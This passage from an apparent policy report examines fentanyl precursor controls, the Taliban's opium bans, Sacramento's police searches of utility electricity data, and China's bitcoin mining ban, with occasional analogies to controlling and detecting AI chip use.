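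Producers eventually switched to chemicals that the rules didn't cover. *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic* describes how cheap and very potent Mexican methamphetamine spread across North America in the 2010s, replacing the American-made drug and reaching places that had never had much. According to *Changes in Stimulant Use Over Time*, seizures in Pennsylvania were 16 times as high in 2023 as in 2008, and larger supplies had driven prices down.

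### The fall in fentanyl deaths

American deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold in fifteen years, then began to fall sharply in mid-2023. *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* (Liu, 2026), testimony to a congressional subcommittee, gives the official counts. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Year | All overdose deaths | Involving synthetic opioids | Not involving them |
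|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 105,007 | 72,776 | 32,231 |
| 2024 | 79,384 | 47,735 | 31,649 |
| 2025 (provisional estimate) | 69,973 | 38,084 | 31,889 |

Nearly all of the decline was in deaths involving synthetic opioids, which fell by 34 per cent in 2024 and by another 20 per cent in 2025.

Vangelov, Humphreys, Caulkins and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, argue that fentanyl itself became scarce. These researchers do not habitually credit supply control. The team includes Peter Reuter and Harold Pollack, whose earlier work with Caulkins found little benefit from tougher policing. Because no sales figures are published for illicit fentanyl, the team combined several kinds of indirect evidence from the United States and Canada.

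In the American data, the purity of fentanyl fell at about the same time as deaths. In Canada, deaths and several signs of supply followed a very similar path. Driscoll (2026), in *Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths*, reports Caulkins's argument that a new policy in one country can't easily explain a fall in both, because their drug policies were very different. The researchers also searched a fentanyl forum on Reddit and found a sharp increase in posts about a "drought". They concluded that a major disruption, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions", began in mid- or late 2023 and continued into 2024.

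### Other explanations for the fall

Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* objects that weaker fentanyl isn't the same as less fentanyl on sale, because dealers may be selling as many bags and pills as before with less of the drug in each. That is true, but dealers who sell the same number of bags with half as much fentanyl in each are selling half as much fentanyl. The objection is stronger as a question about causes, because dealers might dilute a drug for reasons other than a shortage. Filter is also right that people who post on Reddit don't represent fentanyl users in general, as the researchers acknowledge.

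Several other things could have reduced deaths. Naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, had become easier to get, and more people may have been receiving treatment. The pandemic had ended. Many of the people at greatest risk had already died. Users may have become more careful, and trouble inside Mexican drug organisations could have disrupted production without any action by China.

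Naloxone and treatment help people who use heroin or prescription painkillers as well as those who use fentanyl. Yet official counts of deaths involving opioids but no synthetic ones fell only 4 per cent between 2023 and 2024, from 6,582 to 6,310. If better emergency care were the main cause of the fall in fentanyl deaths, this group should probably have improved more, although it is small and its members differ from fentanyl users in other ways. The earlier deaths of the most vulnerable users could explain a decline confined to fentanyl, but not a fall in purity. Neither comparison rules out a disruption that started in Mexico.

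The case for crediting China is weaker than the case for a shortage, mainly because of the timing. China placed all fentanyl-type drugs under control in May 2019, defining them by their chemical structure so that makers couldn't evade the law by slightly changing the molecule. Direct exports of finished fentanyl declined, and Chinese suppliers increasingly sold precursors to Mexican producers instead. China's next clear move was to warn chemical companies in November 2023, just after Presidents Biden and Xi met in San Francisco. It brought three more fentanyl precursors under control in September 2024 and another two in July 2025.

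Deaths had begun to fall by the middle of 2023, before any of the later measures. American prosecutors charged three Chinese chemical companies that June, which may have frightened other suppliers. Chinese officials may also have acted privately before acting publicly, though nobody has shown that they did. Liu considers a supply shock plausible but warns that it isn't settled whether China reduced American deaths. That seems right, and it is more cautious than the Axios headline *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses*.

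### Whether the fentanyl shortage has lasted

Earlier shortages of this kind have mostly ended within two years. Fentanyl deaths had been falling for about two and a half years by the end of 2025, longer than experts expected, according to Driscoll, even though producers could still switch to other chemicals and methods. The decline slowed in 2025, and provisional counts can change. Deaths are also only an indirect measure of supply, since they might stay low after fentanyl became plentiful again if fewer people were using it.

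There are signs that suppliers are substituting other drugs. Liu notes that veterinary sedatives now commonly turn up in fentanyl powder, and that American prosecutors have charged Chinese companies over another family of synthetic opioids, the nitazenes. Some of the sedatives were in fentanyl before the shortage, however, so they aren't clear evidence of substitution. Sellers of counterfeit Quaaludes did much the same with diazepam when their methaqualone powder ran out. Filter argues more broadly that supply disruptions usually lead to new harms that cancel out the gains. That happened after OxyContin was reformulated, but so far it hasn't shown up in total American overdose deaths, which were about 35,000 lower in 2025 than in 2023.

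### How often precursor controls work

Giommoni and colleagues found 26 studies that met their standards, covering 37 laws or enforcement actions. They judged 14 of these effective and 23 ineffective. Of the 26 studies, 23 concerned methamphetamine, none dealt with fentanyl, and 20 came from the United States. The most recent action dated from 2010.

| What the authorities did | Number studied | Effective |
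|---|---|---|
| Closed a company that was diverting chemicals | 2 | 2 |
| Controlled wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Controlled retail sales | 25 | 7 |

Two closures are too few to establish a success rate, and researchers may have chosen to study them because something dramatic happened. The figure for retail controls also makes them look more effective than they were, since several of the seven reduced the number of small laboratories without raising the drug's price. Some successes may also have been counted twice. The review counts a 1995 American law separately from that year's crackdown on suppliers, and attributes a 48 per cent fall in California's hospital admissions to the law. Dobkin and Nicosia found a 50 per cent fall in the same state at about the same time, and both figures probably measure largely the same shortage.

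The largest reported effects are on heroin and cocaine. After a 1989 American law made wholesalers keep records of their chemical sales, the price of heroin rose by 93 per cent, and the effects lasted between two and five years. After a 2006 control on a chemical used to process cocaine, the price of cocaine doubled and the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by about a third, and researchers were still finding effects seven years later. Giommoni and colleagues call for more proof of such remarkable results. They point out that other countries also import their cocaine from South America, so if the American control disrupted production there, prices should have jumped in those countries too.

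The review found no sign that users moved to other drugs. But in seven of the studies, there was a high risk that an unrelated event had influenced the outcome. None of the studies examined enforcement in depth, so it is unclear whether the controls worked because companies obeyed a new rule or because inspectors forced them to comply.

### Why some controls worked

Controls had a better chance when a few companies supplied most of an input. Haislip had to persuade five governments to stop methaqualone from reaching the United States, and even that trade was less concentrated than the manufacture of AI chips is today. Any pharmacy could supply a small methamphetamine laboratory. Fentanyl is an intermediate case. NSDPI's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), from a University of Virginia institute, finds that fentanyl precursors come mostly from China and India and enter Mexico mainly through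 one port, Manzanillo. But many Chinese companies can make or broker these chemicals, and most of their business is legal.

A concentrated supply does little to help regulators if drug makers have an easy alternative. Giommoni and colleagues think this is why methamphetamine shortages usually ended sooner than those of heroin and cocaine, whose producers have fewer substitutes and can't relocate as easily. When the Czech Republic tightened its rules in 2009, traffickers bought precursors in neighbouring countries and arrests didn't change. Manufacturers can now also supply ingredients from an earlier stage of production, or design a new chemical that no government has listed and that has no lawful use. A rule that covers a whole chemical family, like China's fentanyl law, leaves fewer gaps.

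The producing country's government also has to be willing to act, and cooperation can demand more of some governments than of others. Hungary gave up a minor export. China would have to police a chemical industry whose products also go into medicines, plastics and textiles, and it has tended to act when fentanyl came up in wider negotiations with the United States. In November 2025, during a dispute in which the United States had imposed tariffs over fentanyl, China required licences to export 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico. It added three more in May 2026, shortly after President Trump visited Beijing. The requirement doesn't cover exports to other countries, so a broker in one of them might be able to buy the chemicals and resell them to Mexico. Liu proposes judging the policy by how many licences China refuses, how many shipments its customs officers seize and how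 many suppliers it prosecutes, but China has published little of the information needed to do this.

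## Afghanistan's opium bans of 2000 and 2022

Unlike a shipment of chemicals, opium poppy stands in open fields for months, so outsiders can measure whether a ban on growing it works. The Taliban banned the crop twice while governing Afghanistan, in July 2000 and April 2022, and each time the area under poppy fell by more than 90 per cent in the first season of enforcement. Bans on a lucrative crop can therefore work, but how long they can last is less clear. The first ended after one season, and cultivation rebounded under the second in 2026.

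### The first ban

The Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, banned poppy a few months before the autumn sowing of 2000. UN surveys recorded about 82,000 hectares in 2000 and about 8,000 in 2001. Most of the 2001 crop was in the north-east, where the Taliban's opponents held territory. The price farmers received for opium rose from about $30 to about $300 a kilogram. The Taliban enforced the ban mainly through local officials, elders and clerics, who warned farmers before they sowed.

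The Taliban lost power in late 2001, so nobody can know whether they could have held cultivation down for a second year. Farmers sowed poppy again that autumn, and by 2002 the area under poppy was back to about 74,000 hectares. The Congressional Research Service (2004) reported that Afghanistan had since become the source of 87 per cent of the world's illicit opium and heroin, despite the efforts of the new government and its allies.

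### The second ban

The 2022 announcement came too late to stop that spring's harvest, and the Taliban enforced the ban only from the following season. Prices jumped in the meantime, so farmers earned $1.36 billion from opium in 2022, up from $425 million in 2021. The figures below for 2022 to 2025 come mostly from UNODC's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025). The area and harvest for 2026 come from Bjelica's *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (2026), and the income from Afghan Paper's *تولید تریاک در افغانستان پنج برابر بیشتر شده است* (2026), a Persian-language summary of the latest UN survey. The last column divides income by harvest.

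| Year | Area under poppy (hectares) | Opium harvest (tons) | Farmers' income from opium | Income per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 232,000 | 6,200 | $1,360 million | $219 |
| 2023 | 10,800 | 333 | $113 million | $339 |
| 2024 | 12,800 | 433 | $260 million | $600 |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 296 | $134 million | $453 |
| 2026 | just over 43,000 | just under 1,500 | $525 million | about $350 |

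Average prices among traders were higher, at $780 a kilogram in 2024, $570 in 2025 and about $500 in 2026. The gap is wide partly because most of the crop now grows in the north-east, where opium is cheapest.

UNODC estimated that poppy cultivation in Helmand, the largest growing province, fell from 122,045 hectares to 142 in one year. A separate analysis by David Mansfield, a researcher on Afghan opium, and the satellite-imagery company Alcis found a similar fall, from more than 120,000 hectares to fewer than 1,000.

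Most former poppy fields probably never had poppy on them in 2023. Farmers put more than two thirds of them under cereals that season, mainly wheat, which they would have had to sow instead of poppy. The Taliban also destroyed poppy crops, and reported clearing 16,000 hectares in 2024, more than 4,000 in 2025 and 22,000 in 2026, though UNODC could not verify the 2025 figure.

The threat of losing a crop alone was probably not enough to stop farmers growing poppy. In 2025 a hectare of poppy in Helmand brought in about $17,000 and a hectare of wheat about $800. If a destroyed crop were the only penalty, poppy would bring in more than wheat on average unless the chance of losing it exceeded 95 per cent. The real threshold is lower because poppy takes more labour, but farmers who obeyed presumably feared further punishment.

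### Counting poppy from above

UNODC analysts look for poppy in high-resolution satellite images. Healthy plants appear bright pink in false-colour versions, but wheat can look much the same, and some farmers mix poppy with other crops. The analysts often compare images from two dates because farmers harvest poppy earlier than most crops that resemble it.

Satellite surveys of poppy also need reports from the ground. In northern Kandahar, many fields that looked like poppy turned out to be cumin. In Badakhshan, a mountainous north-eastern province, the first reading of the 2025 images showed few poppy fields, although local reports described as much sowing as the year before. Farmers had sown the poppy, but much of it had failed for lack of water. Without the ground reports, UNODC might have attributed the effects of a drought to the ban.

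Satellite estimates of poppy cultivation also depend on when the images are taken. About 87 per cent of the land that the Taliban reported clearing in 2025 had lost its poppy before the satellite passed over, so the estimate of 10,200 hectares excludes it. If the eradication figures are right, farmers sowed closer to 13,700 hectares.

Despite these limits, analysts can assess the result without relying on the Taliban. A Taliban spokesman rejected the 2026 findings, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation, production in Afghanistan* (2026), but others can buy satellite images and check the UN's estimates, as Mansfield and Alcis did in 2023.

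Farmers have started to hide their poppy crops. Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026) describes small plots inside cereal fields and walled compounds, and staggered planting and harvesting. In Helmand, more than 90 per cent of the poppy fields in the 2026 survey were hidden in such ways. Hiding limits how much farmers can grow, because a plot behind a courtyard wall is far smaller than an open field. Poppy also needs sunlight, so growers can't easily move a large crop indoors, where data-centre owners keep their chips.

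### How stocks kept the trade going

Opium keeps for years, and Afghan farmers and traders had a lot of it. UNODC's *Afghanistan Drug Insights Volume 4* (2025) estimates that stocks of opiates stood at 13,200 tons at the end of 2022, more than twice that year's harvest. Each year, the stock changes as follows:

stock at the end = stock at the start + harvest − outflow

Outflow is everything that leaves the stock, including exports, local use and seizures. KabulNow (2026) quotes a UNODC estimate that stocks could last until the end of 2026 if consumption stayed at its level before the ban. The original stock plus the harvests of 2023 to 2025 comes to about 14,260 tons, and spreading that over four years gives an outflow of roughly 3,600 tons a year. With the larger 2026 harvest added, the sums look like this:

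| Year | Stock at the start (tons) | Harvest | Outflow | Stock at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,200 | 333 | 3,600 | 9,933 |
| 2024 | 9,933 | 433 | 3,600 | 6,766 |
| 2025 | 6,766 | 296 | 3,600 | 3,462 |
| 2026 | 3,462 | 1,500 | 3,600 | 1,362 |

The 2023 harvest was enough to cover only about a tenth of what left the country that year, but stocks could in principle keep the trade at full volume for nearly four years after cultivation collapsed. A halt to AI chip production would also leave a stock of chips already in use.

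The example also shows why pressure to plant may grow. At 3,600 tons a year, the 1,362 tons left at the end would last four and a half months. To supply that amount each year without stocks, farmers would need about 103,000 hectares at the 2026 yield, more than twice the area they planted that year.

The weakest assumption is that the outflow stayed constant. Higher prices and cautious sellers may have slowed exports, and the weight of opium and heroin seized fell by about half after 2021. If the outflow was 2,700 tons a year, nearly 5,000 tons would remain at the end of 2026. But recent seizure data suggest that stocks are running down.

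People who held opium when the ban began profited greatly, because a ton worth $75,000 in 2022 was worth $750,000 two years later. UNODC valued the whole stock at between $4.6 billion and $5.9 billion, or 23 to 29 per cent of the country's GDP in 2023. Large traders and exporters probably held 60 per cent of it, while only 30 per cent of farmers had any, mostly in small or modest amounts. The large traders therefore had much less reason than farmers to resist the ban.

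### What it cost farmers

Farmers' income from opium fell by 92 per cent in 2023. Before the ban, the crop had provided up to half of growers' household income. Cotton, one of the better legal alternatives, brought in about $1,600 a hectare in 2025, a tenth of what poppy earned in Helmand. Euronews' *Afghan farmers suffer heavy losses after Taliban ban opium poppy cultivation* (2025) reports a UNODC survey in which 85 per cent of families in northern provinces had been unable to replace their poppy income.

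Up to a quarter of the farmland in parts of Helmand and Farah went out of use within three years. Farmers had used opium income to make dry land arable, but wheat didn't earn enough to keep it in cultivation. During the same years, drought, cuts in foreign aid and the return of about four million Afghans from neighbouring countries added to the hardship caused by the ban.

Between May and July 2025, farmers in Badakhshan fought eradication teams, burning the teams' tractors and setting up roadblocks. The clashes killed around a dozen civilians. The Taliban suspended eradication for a time and cut off the internet.

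Opium cultivation rose significantly in Helmand, Badakhshan and Badghis in 2026. Farmers in the three provinces told Bjelica's interviewers that year about debts, water shortages and poor returns from legal crops. Better rain also raised the average opium yield from about 29 to 35 kilograms a hectare.

### Where the poppy went

Cultivation moved north-east, but for three years the shift was tiny compared with the national decline. Badakhshan gained about 2,300 hectares, going from 4,305 in 2022 to 6,639 in 2025, while Helmand lost more than 121,000. The shift became substantial in 2026, when the north-east had about 76 per cent of the national area, or roughly 33,000 hectares, compared with 4,920 before the ban. That increase offset about an eighth of the decline in the rest of the country.

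Evidence that cultivation moved abroad is more fragmentary. Two countries near Afghanistan reported destroying 13,200 hectares of poppy in 2023, up from 5,868 the year before, but eradication can rise because governments try harder, even if farmers plant no more. Bjelica's team interviewed two Afghans who had gone to grow poppy in Pakistan's Balochistan and Iran's Sistan Baluchistan. World Border Congress' *Myanmar’s opium cultivation reaches ten-year peak* reports that Myanmar's poppy area grew from 45,200 to 53,100 hectares in 2025. UNODC connects this increase with years of conflict and economic instability. Even if the Afghan ban caused all of Myanmar's increase, the added area would replace less than 4 per cent of what Afghanistan lost.

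Opium prices in Afghanistan fell in 2025 although the harvest was smaller. New supply from other countries could explain the fall, as could traders selling their stocks faster or the market settling down after a shock. UNODC thinks all three may have played a part.

### Heroin since the ban

Heroin became scarcer after a delay. In Afghanistan, its wholesale price rose from a long-run average of about $2,200 a kilogram to more than $6,000 by the first half of 2024. In 12 countries where Afghan heroin is sold, the price of a pure gram went from about $250 in 2023 to almost $500 in 2024, and purity fell. By 2026 there were early signs that supplies in Europe were shrinking.

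The added cost of opium can't explain much of that rise by itself. UNODC's conversion rates imply that a kilogram of pure heroin takes about 18 kilograms of opium, so the rise in opium's price from $75 to $750 a kilogram would add about $12 to the cost of a pure gram, or a twentieth of the actual increase. Either dealers raised their prices in proportion, as the multiplicative model of drug prices predicts, or heroin was scarce and buyers bid up its price. Falling purity and smaller seizures fit scarcity better. Large enough cuts in supply at the source can therefore affect distant buyers.

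According to Amu TV, UNODC has warned that traffickers and users could switch to synthetic opioids, which are often more dangerous than heroin.

### Will and means

The Taliban succeeded at first, without advanced technology or rich informants, because they controlled the villages where poppy grew and were prepared to impoverish the people who lived there. The governments between the two bans also opposed opium, but they seem to have lacked the means to suppress it in some districts and the will in others. They did not control much of the growing land, and the Congressional Research Service described corrupt officials and warlords who lived off the trade. *Afghanistan and the Opium World Market* (Kreutzmann, 2007) also strongly links poppy cultivation to deteriorating state control.

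Political will alone hasn't been enough for the Taliban to suppress all drugs either. Their 2022 ban covers all narcotics, but a methamphetamine laboratory is much easier to hide than a poppy field. Methamphetamine seizures in and around Afghanistan were about 50 per cent more frequent at the end of 2024 than in the third quarter of 2021, and the drug later became cheaper. Some of it may come from other countries, so this doesn't prove that the ban failed inside Afghanistan.

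The 2026 rebound is harder to interpret. ABC News' *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan poppy cultivation* (2026) quotes the Taliban's foreign minister calling the fight against narcotics one of the administration's greatest achievements, and the reported eradication area was the highest in three years. But enforcement may have weakened relative to the area planted. If 87 per cent of eradication came before the satellite images every year, as in 2025, farmers lost about 60 per cent of what they sowed in 2024 and about 35 per cent in 2026. These percentages depend on unverified Taliban figures, but they fit Kleiman's idea of swamping, because each grower ran a smaller risk in 2026 even though the Taliban cleared more poppy than in 2024.

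## Indoor cannabis and banned bitcoin mining: finding hidden users of electricity

Satellites could track Afghan poppy because most of it grew in open fields. Indoor cannabis farms and bitcoin mines are hidden under a roof, but they use a lot of electricity, steadily, and nearly all of it turns into heat. AI chips also draw steady power and give off heat, so past efforts to find these farms and mines are a rough guide to how easily police could find hidden computing.

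### What a meter can show

Indoor cannabis growers use powerful lamps in place of sunlight. According to City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over police access to electricity data, young plants usually get 18 hours of light a day and mature ones get 12. A monthly meter reading shows that a house uses a lot of power, and hourly readings can also show lamps going on and off at the same times each day.

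Bitcoin miners run computers that guess at a number trillions of times a second. A correct guess lets the miner add the next batch of transactions to bitcoin's public ledger and collect new coins. The machines earn money only while they run, so most miners leave them on day and night, and their power use is nearly constant.

Sacramento's police took an interest in homes that used at least 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month, an average draw of 3.9 kilowatts, or roughly three times that of a typical American home. Grow lamps drawing 7.8 kilowatts for 12 hours a day would reach that threshold on their own. So would one server with eight H100 chips, which can draw about 10 kilowatts around the clock. AI data centres can draw thousands of times as much power as one such server.

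### How Sacramento searched its customers' records

Around 2014, a Sacramento police captain worked out a system with the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), the publicly owned electricity company. About every three months, a civilian police employee asked SMUD for every customer above the threshold, one zip code at a time. The employee removed addresses outside the city and sent the list back. SMUD then checked which remaining customers used power in a 12-hour or 18-hour pattern, and officers received only those addresses.

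Customers who used less than 8,000 kilowatt-hours usually got a letter giving them 30 days to correct any violation. Above that level, officers investigated the address and asked a judge for a search warrant if they found enough evidence. CapRadio, a local public radio station, reviewed more than 40 warrant applications from 2018 and 2019 and found that police had often done little in-person surveillance.

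The threshold fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours in 2014 to 2,800 by 2023, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group whose lawyers brought the lawsuit. The city attributes the drop to more efficient growing equipment. But a lower threshold also catches more homes that are large or have electric cars or air conditioners.

### What the searches found

The city's expert counted 575 search warrants between 2018 and 2023 that originated in SMUD's data, and 97 per cent of them led to the seizure of an illegal farm. That is about 558 farms, or 93 a year. Elsewhere in its filing, the city gives nearly the same percentage as the share of all its cannabis-farm investigations that began with SMUD's data. Both claims could be true, but the city cites the same part of the expert's report for each, so one may be a mistake.

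Neither number is a detection rate. The first shows that police were usually right about a property by the time they visited it, and the second counts only farms that police heard about.

Most of the customers whose data SMUD handed over were probably not growers. EFF counts more than 33,000 tips from SMUD to police in about a decade. If SMUD sent them at an even rate, it sent around 20,000 in the six years that produced the 575 warrants, or about one warrant for every 35 tips. The comparison is rough because the tips went to other police forces too, some homes may appear more than once, and some growers may have stopped after a warning letter.

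A hypothetical example shows how a second check can make most warrants right even when most tips are wrong. Suppose a city has 200,000 homes and 200 of them contain cannabis farms. A check of monthly electricity use flags 190 of the farms and 1 per cent of the other homes, or 1,998. Only about 9 per cent of the flagged homes contain a farm. A second check, of daily patterns of use, keeps 90 per cent of the flagged farms and 2 per cent of the flagged ordinary homes. That leaves 171 farms and 40 ordinary homes, so 81 per cent of the remaining addresses are farms. Together, the two checks miss 29 of the 200 farms.

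Sacramento's second check was much stricter than that. In October 2023 the city's list had 4,800 high users, and SMUD found the lighting pattern at four of them. The next three lists, in March, August and December 2024, contained nine, six and nine customers. Even if all 28 were growers, the rate would be about a quarter of the earlier rate of warrants. Growers may have left the city or the trade, or the check may have become too strict to catch many of those who stayed, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

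The city says it knows of no other effective way to find farms early. Without the data, police would wait for complaints and emergency calls, and by then a house might already have burned or been robbed. The city's expert cites a study suggesting that houses converted for growing are 24 times as likely to create a fire hazard, and a 2017 newspaper count of 76 cannabis-related robberies. These are reasons to look for the farms, but they don't show that searching a whole zip code was the only way to find them.

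### When the signal misleads

SMUD's analysts admitted that high use could come from air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house. One analyst had used 3,500 kilowatt-hours the month before, well over the threshold.

Alfonso Nguyen, one of the people who sued, has a spinal cord injury that stops his body from regulating its temperature. In a sworn statement, Nguyen (2025) says he runs heat pumps or air conditioning almost constantly and charges an electric wheelchair at home. Two sheriff's deputies came to his home unannounced in May 2020. Nguyen has never grown marijuana, but according to EFF, deputies told him that SMUD had reported his power use, accused him of growing marijuana and threatened to arrest him.

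Other complaints concern whom the police chose to pursue. Sacramento fined property owners nearly $100 million in two years, and EFF says more than 85 per cent of the fines went to owners of Asian descent. It also says a police official removed non-Asian names from one of SMUD's lists. In its *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025), SMUD denies that it edited lists in this way and points out that the residents' own expert agreed that meter data can't reveal race. Bias could still have entered when people decided which addresses to investigate. Many of those fined were landlords who told CapRadio that their tenants had taken advantage of them.

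Heat can mislead police as well. In May 2021 West Midlands Police in England raided an industrial unit near Birmingham that they thought was a cannabis farm. They had heard that many people visited at different times of day, they could see wiring and ventilation ducts, and a police drone had detected a strong source of heat. Inside they found about 100 computers mining bitcoin on stolen electricity. Mining is legal in Britain, so the only apparent crime was the theft. The police were right that someone was using a lot of power, but they could not determine from outside what it was for.

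### Heat and the American constitution

The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution limits how American police can collect such evidence from homes. It forbids unreasonable searches, and courts generally expect police to get a warrant before searching a home. Cases are more difficult when police can collect the evidence without going inside.

At 3:20 a.m. on 16 January 1992, William Elliott, a federal agent, and Dan Haas used a thermal imager to scan Danny Kyllo's house in Florence, Oregon, from Elliott's car. The scan, which took a few minutes, showed that the roof over the garage and one side wall were much warmer than the neighbouring homes. A judge issued a warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and Kyllo's electricity bills, and agents found more than 100 cannabis plants.

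The Supreme Court ruled for Kyllo by five votes to four. In *Kyllo v. United States*, Scalia (2001) wrote for the majority that the scan was itself a search. Under this ruling, when officers use a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that they could previously have learned only by entering it, the search is presumptively unreasonable without a warrant.

The four dissenters, led by Justice John Paul Stevens, replied that the imager had only measured heat on the outside of the walls. A neighbour might notice the same heat when snow melted faster on one part of a roof. They considered it ordinary police reasoning to draw conclusions from heat that had already left the building.

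The majority's test may protect less as thermal cameras spread. One that attaches to a phone now costs about $200, and people use them to find draughts and lost pets. If courts decide that such cameras are in general public use, police may be able to scan houses without a warrant. The ruling is also about homes, and the Supreme Court had already held in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986) that photographing an industrial plant from the air was not a search. The owner of a warehouse full of computers could therefore probably expect less protection than Kyllo got.

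### Meter readings and the constitution

Electricity records raise a further problem because the utility already has them. American courts have often held that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they give to a third party. California courts have applied similar reasoning to a home's total power use, but smart meters record far more than the total.

Naperville, Illinois, installed electricity meters that took a reading every 15 minutes, kept the data for up to three years and gave residents no way to opt out. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville*, a federal appeals court held that collecting these readings was a search (Kanne 2018). Each kind of appliance draws power in its own way, so the readings could show when people slept, ate or went out. They could also identify grow lights more reliably than a thermal imager. The court rejected the argument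 that residents gave up their privacy by sharing the data with a third party, because people who need electricity have no real choice about sharing it.

Naperville still won, because the court found the search reasonable. The city collected the data to run its grid and had promised not to give it to police without a warrant or court order. Kanne warned that the ruling might change if the city took readings more often or if police could get the data more easily. Kerr (2018), in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*, adds that under the court's reasoning the collection counts as a search only until smart meters come into general public use.

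### The Sacramento ruling

Sacramento police received the results of the utility's search several times a year, the feature Kanne warned about. The residents who sued in 2022 still lost their constitutional claim, but they won under a California privacy law that covers utilities' customer data.

That law bars publicly owned utilities from disclosing the data, but one of its exceptions lets them answer a police request that relates to an "ongoing investigation". The city argued that its search for illegal farms was a single, continuous investigation. It also argued, reasonably, that if police needed probable cause before asking for the data, the exception would have no use, because they could get a court order instead.

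Judge Shelleyanne Chang rejected this reading in November 2025. She held that regular requests for whole zip codes, without any report or evidence of a crime, were not an investigation. The exception still has some use, because police can have a report about a particular house well before they have probable cause. She also noted that the request form, which SMUD had drafted, had the words "ongoing investigation" preprinted on it.

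Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), dated 8 January, orders SMUD to stop giving police customer data by zip code unless there is an ongoing investigation. The city won on both claims, so the order binds only SMUD. EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), filed in March, asks for about $2.09 million and quotes SMUD's promise to "happily comply". The police had made no requests since November 2024.

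EFF's lawyers think utilities throughout California must now refuse such requests. Other utilities would be wise to heed the ruling, but a trial court's decision does not bind other courts. Police may still ask about a particular address they have reason to suspect, but they can no longer search everybody's data for suspects, which is how they say they found most farms.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

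China's government could look at electricity records without a warrant, and it was trying to stop bitcoin mining, which is much more like AI computing than growing cannabis is. In May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a crackdown on mining. At the time China had about half of the world's bitcoin mining, measured by *hash rate*, the number of guesses that miners' computers make each second.

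The first three rows below show the best-known estimates of where mining takes place, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The last row comes from Hashrate Index, a mining data service, as Reuters reported in November 2025.

| Period | China's estimated share of world hash rate |
|---|---|
| Before the ban | About half |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 to January 2022 | 21.11% |
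| October 2025 | About 14% |

Taken literally, the Cambridge data would mean that Chinese miners all stopped within weeks and that many of them started again together in September. The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China* reports that the Cambridge researchers thought such a sudden change unlikely, given the physical constraints, and suspected a limitation in their method.

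Cambridge estimates where miners are without observing their machines. Most miners join *pools*, groups that combine their guesses and share the rewards. Some pools tell Cambridge where their members' internet connections appear to be, and Cambridge assumes that miners in other pools are spread in a similar way. The estimate can be wrong if the cooperating pools aren't typical, or if a miner's connection appears to come from another country. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* attributes the zero to miners who stayed in China and hid their location until they thought it was safe to reveal it.

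The world total offers a partial check, because analysts estimate it from how quickly the network solves its puzzles, wherever the computers are. Verdict, a technology news site, reports that it fell by up to 40 per cent after the ban. Suppose the total was 100 before the ban, with 50 in China, and then fell to 60. If miners outside China carried on as before, 10 of the 60 must still have been in China, or 17 per cent of the new total. China's share could have been zero only if miners elsewhere had expanded by a fifth within a couple of months. Some did expand, so the true share may have been lower than 17 per cent, but it was probably not zero.

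The ban seems to have stopped most Chinese mining very quickly. By January 2022 the world total was roughly back to its level before the ban, but China's share had fallen from about half to 21 per cent, so Chinese mining was still down by nearly 60 per cent.

### Mining in China since the ban

The estimates imply that China had more mining capacity four years after the ban than before it, even though its share of the world's hash rate had fallen to 14 per cent by 2025. The world's hash rate reached around 180 exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) a second in May 2021 and was more than 1,000 in October 2025. China's share therefore rose from about 90 exahashes a second, half of the 2021 figure, to more than 140. Newer machines make many more guesses for the same electricity, so miners in China may not have used more power.

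Another firm that Reuters consulted, CryptoQuant, put China's share higher, at 15 to 20 per cent. Equipment sales also suggest that mining has returned to China, and this evidence does not rely on internet connections to locate miners. Canaan, a maker of mining machines, earned 2.8 per cent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 per cent in 2024. Buyers in China could resell the machines abroad, but the sales and location estimates together make a real revival likely.

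### Power companies and local officials

The Chinese authorities worked mainly through the electricity supply. In June 2021 officials in Sichuan, a province with many dams, told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines. Inner Mongolia set up a hotline for reporting miners. In September national agencies banned new mining projects and ordered local governments to phase out existing ones. The central bank and other agencies also declared all cryptocurrency business illegal, and the national planning agency called for higher electricity prices for anyone still mining. A large mine can't run without a power contract, and the state owns the grid companies, so the first cuts took effect almost at once.

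Local governments had reasons to be less enthusiastic about the ban. Dams in Sichuan produce more power in the rainy season than local customers need, and Xinjiang, in the far west, can't send all its electricity to the cities that would buy it. Miners can move their machines to wherever power is available and pay for electricity that might otherwise go to waste. One miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that mining had revived there because of this surplus power.

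In Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, the Communist Party secretary Xiao Yi supported a mining company that at one point used about a tenth of the city's electricity. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2023 for bribery and abuse of power. The case shows that enforcing a national ban can depend on local officials who gain from the trade, even in a state with as much control over its territory as China. The bribery charges went well beyond mining, however, so the sentence doesn't show how Beijing would punish an official only for tolerating miners.

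### Where the miners went

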